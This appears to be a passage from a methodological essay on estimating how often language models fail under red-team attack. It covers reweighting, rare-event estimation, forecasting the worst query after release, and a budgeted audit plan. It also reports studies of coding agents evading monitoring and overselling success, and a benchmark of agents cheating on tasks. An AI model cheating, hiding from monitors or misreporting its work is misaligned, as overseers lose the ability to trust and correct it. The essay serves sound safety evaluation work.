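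The reweighted estimate can still be very noisy. Suppose 99% of a generator's prompts belong to family A and hit 0.1% of the time, and 1% belong to family B and hit 20% of the time. The mean hit rate is about 0.3%. A search that draws 90% of its queries from family B has a raw hit rate of 18%. After reweighting, each hit from B counts as 0.011 hits and each hit from A as 9.9. In 1,000 queries, the search usually gets no hits from A, and the estimate is about 0.2%. About one time in ten, it gets at least one hit from A, and the estimate is 1.2% or more. The standard error is 0.31 percentage points, compared with 0.17 for a plain random sample of 1,000 prompts. Splitting the queries equally between the families would reduce the standard error to 0.14 points.

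Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, apply the same formula to the target's answers to a single query. They alter the target's internal activations so that harmful answers become more common, sample from the altered model, and weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. The estimates matched those from plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. But the method requires access to the model's weights, which outside testers of commercial models don't have.

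In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model, not the altered one. They regularly move the budget to partial answers that seem more likely to end in the rare event, judging by the model's internal state. In weighted-ensemble methods generally, when the tester splits a partial answer into four copies, each copy gets a quarter of its weight, so the extra sampling doesn't inflate the estimate.

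### Claims about the generator, the users and the worst prompt

A limit from the rule of three or a random audit applies to the generator that wrote the prompts, and users write different prompts. If no prompt is more than ten times as common among users as it is from the generator, the users' mean hit rate can be at most ten times the generator's, so a limit of 0.3% for the generator becomes 3% for users. If users write a kind of prompt that the generator never produces, the test sets no limit on the users' hit rate.

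Data from real use support a claim about users more directly. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real coding-agent sessions and found severe cases of evading monitoring in around 2% of them and of overselling success in around 2%. Part of the data came from a public collection and the rest from Zhang's organisation, Transluce. Sessions by the same person or on the same project probably resemble each other, and other companies' users may differ, so the uncertainty is larger than a count of 8,600 suggests.

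Bounding the hit rate of the worst prompt is harder still. If a share *s* of the generator's prompts hit at least half the time, the mean hit rate is at least *s*/2. A limit of 0.3% on the mean therefore allows up to 0.6% of all prompts, or one in 167, to hit half the time. The test can also miss a prompt that always hits. If the generator produces such a prompt once in 10,000 tries, a test with 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of missing it.

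Small changes in wording can greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had a language model write 25 rewordings of each of 309 harmful queries, without trying to make them more effective. For one query on Llama-3.1-8B, the estimated chance of a harmful answer was about one in 8 million for the original and 28% for the worst rewording. The one-in-8-million estimate is uncertain because their check used 10,000 plain samples per query, too few to confirm a rate that low, but 28% is easy to verify.

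A search can therefore show that the worst prompt is at least as bad as the worst one it found, but not that nothing worse exists.

A regret bound alone supports none of these claims, because regret can be low with many hits or with none. Adding the guaranteed regret to the expected number of hits and dividing by the budget gives an upper limit on the top rate, but one run doesn't reveal the expected number of hits, especially under a rule that produces either none or thousands. The guarantee also assumes that good prompts are not too rare, which is what the team wants to find out.

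### From a test to a billion queries

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates the average number of failures after release by multiplying the number of queries by the estimated failure rate. If the upper limit on that rate is 0.3%, a million queries could produce up to 3,000 failures on average. To show that they would produce fewer than one on average, a team would need about three million test queries without a hit. The paper assumes that queries are independent, but the average doesn't depend on this, because correlation affects how unevenly the failures arrive. The paper also recalculates its rates under three definitions of failure, ranging from harmful answers alone to any answer that is harmful, gibberish or not a refusal.

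A developer may care more about the worst query that users will send. Jones and colleagues forecast its hit rate as follows:

1. Estimate the hit rate *p* of every query in the test set.
2. Convert each hit rate into a score, −ln(−ln *p*), which rises with *p*.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of queries after release, and convert the score back into a hit rate.

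Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the top 1% have hit rates above 10^−6 and the top 0.1% have hit rates above 10^−4. The developer would almost certainly see no hits after trying each query once. Under the straight-line assumption, every tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the exponent by the same factor, here 4/6. The highest hit rate forecast among 10,000 queries is then 10^−2.67, or 0.2%, rising to 1.7% among 100,000 queries and 6.5% among a million.

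Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous substances, with test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and deployments of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast hit rate of the worst query was within a factor of ten of the true rate 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.4 for a method that fits a log-normal distribution to all the queries. If the 72% and the 1.7 cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The forecasts were too low, which is the dangerous direction, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal method.

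Most of these tests used the probability of one particular harmful text, which the team could calculate from the model's word probabilities. A smaller experiment counted any answer that contained a key term, and its average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1.5. That experiment needed 100 to 500 answers per query, and the method only works if at least ten queries have measurable hit rates. Biroli, who extrapolates how many requests survive an attack, also uses the requests with unmeasurably low rates. He keeps every request the attack never succeeded on in the fit and treats its rate as known only to be small.

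The same forecasts can help divide a red team's budget. Jones and colleagues used them to choose between two query generators, where the better one produced 10 to 100 times fewer queries for the same budget. They chose correctly 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the generator that was more often the right one. When the true difference was more than a factor of 100, they chose correctly 79% of the time.

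The experiments never extrapolated by more than three orders of magnitude, and going from 1,000 test queries to a billion means extrapolating by six. Their test and deployment queries also came from the same source. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) points out that such forecasts can go wrong when users send a rare kind of input that the test set lacks. It proposes training the model itself so that its highest risk scores on a small set of inputs predict those on a much larger one, and it reports much more accurate forecasts with little or no loss of safety.

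Angell and colleagues also forecast the worst of many queries, using their weighted estimates as the hit rates. They split their 7,725 rewordings at random, with 30% for the test and 70% for the simulated deployment, and the forecasts were reliable. However, the deployment set was little more than twice as large as the test set, and a random split puts rewordings of the same request in both. The result shows that the method can make forecasts for new wordings of requests already in the test set, which is easier than making them for new requests.

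For the lowest rates, researchers are trying to calculate the probability from the model's internals. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) covers probabilities between 10^−5 and 10^−9. One approach removes the correlations between a model's internal values and then treats the values as independent. According to the paper, this mostly overestimates rare events, because uncorrelated values can still depend on each other.

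Searching for failures doesn't replace a forecast. Jones and colleagues note that an optimiser can find failures too rare to matter in practice and can miss common ones by searching in the wrong place.

### What 25 scenarios can support

In December 2026, Gray Swan published a comparison of how often 20 models cheat as agents on ordinary tasks. A model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.8% and Gemini 4 Neon 8.0%. The highest score was 62.8%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). The same article reports that the scenarios belong to 11 environments and that each variant of a scenario runs five times.

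With one variant per scenario, each score would come from 125 runs and be a multiple of 0.8%. Published scores of 1.1% and 4.1% aren't, so some scenarios probably have several variants. Either way, repeated runs of one scenario form a family, and so do scenarios in the same environment.

If a model never cheated in 125 runs, the limit on its cheating rate would depend on what the claim covers:

| What counts as independent | Number | Limit if there is no cheating |
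|---|---|---|
| Runs | 125 | 2.4% |
| Scenarios | 25 | 11% |
| Environments | 11 | 24% |

The first row applies only to claims about these 25 scenarios. For a claim about other scenarios of the same kind, the correct value is between those in the first and last rows, depending on the correlations.

The gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be explained by the choice of scenarios, even if each environment counts as only one observation. Smaller gaps are less certain. For Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 4.1%, Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%, about as wide as 140 independent runs would produce. Gemini 4 Neon's 8.0% is just above that range and has its own uncertainty, so these figures alone don't establish which of the two cheats less. Comparing them scenario by scenario could be more precise, because some scenarios lead every model to cheat more often, and subtracting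 one model's rate from the other's within each scenario cancels out that shared effect.

An average also doesn't show whether failures are concentrated in one scenario. GPT-6.2 Astra's score of 0.8% is an average over 25 scenarios, so the scenario rates add up to about 20 percentage points. The model may have cheated rarely in several scenarios, or in about a fifth of the runs of one scenario and never in the others.

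Gray Swan's researchers wrote the scenarios, and users' tasks may be quite different, so 0.8% doesn't imply 8,000 cases of cheating per million real tasks. The scores also don't measure how often a model would cheat in the worst possible scenario. Some cheating may also go undetected. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, treats the rates from its own cheating tests as lower limits because its automated monitor may miss cases.

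### A plan for 10,000 queries

Suppose a red team has a long list of attack instructions, and a fixed attacker model can write many prompts from each. The prompts from one instruction form a family. The team wants to find as many failures as possible and also to report how common they are. It could divide its budget like this:

| Stage | Queries | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 1,500 | 15 prompts from each of 100 random families |
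| Search | 4,500 | Any adaptive rule that suits the goal |
| Confirmation | 500 | 100 new queries with each of five prompts |
| Random audit | 3,500 | 10 prompts from each of 350 new random families |

Before the first query, the team writes down this division, its definition of a failure and the claims it hopes to make. Otherwise it could stop searching or change the definition when the results look good.

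In the pilot, every prompt gets one query. Suppose this produces 15 hits, a rate of 1%, from eight families with 4, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1 hits. The variance in hits per family is 0.35, compared with 0.15 for independent prompts, so the estimated correlation within families is about 0.10. This estimate is rough because only eight families had hits, so the team should repeat its later calculations with a correlation of 0.20.

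In the search stage, the team starts from the eight families that produced hits but keeps trying others. The attacker may learn as it goes, but the team keeps a copy of the original attacker for the audit. The team reports a list of failures to fix, with no overall hit rate.

To confirm the results, the team queries each of the five prompts with the best records 100 more times in new conversations and estimates its hit rate from those queries alone. If the top-ranked prompt produces 62 hits, its hit rate is between 52% and 71% with 95% confidence.

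For the random audit, the original attacker writes the prompts and the team runs them at random times during the search, so an update to the target or a silent block affects both the audit and the search. With ten prompts per family and a correlation of 0.10 within families, 3,500 queries give about as much information as 3,500/1.9 ≈ 1,840 independent ones. If 28 of the 3,500 hit, the estimated rate is 0.8%, with a 95% interval of about 0.4% to 1.2%. At a correlation of 0.20, the interval is 0.3% to 1.3%.

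A person then checks the hits and a random sample of the misses for judge errors. After that, the report can make three separate claims. The first is that new prompts from this generator hit about 0.8% of the time, reported with the interval and the assumed correlation. The second is that at least one prompt hits more than half the time, and worse ones may exist. The third is that the rate among real users is unknown, unless the team has data on what they ask.

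The plan has no budget left to forecast the worst query after release. Measuring the hit rates of just 100 prompts with 100 answers each would use the whole budget, and a prompt that produces a hit once in 1,000 tries would usually show none in 100 answers.

On a stronger target, the pilot and the audit might both find nothing. With a correlation of 0.10 estimated on a weaker target, the audit would put an upper bound of about 0.16% on the mean hit rate. Without an estimate of the correlation, the team can rely only on the number of families, and the bound is 0.86%. To claim a rate below 0.1%, a team would have to run about 5,700 audit queries with no hits, even at a correlation of 0.10. It could run many fewer by using more families with fewer prompts from each.
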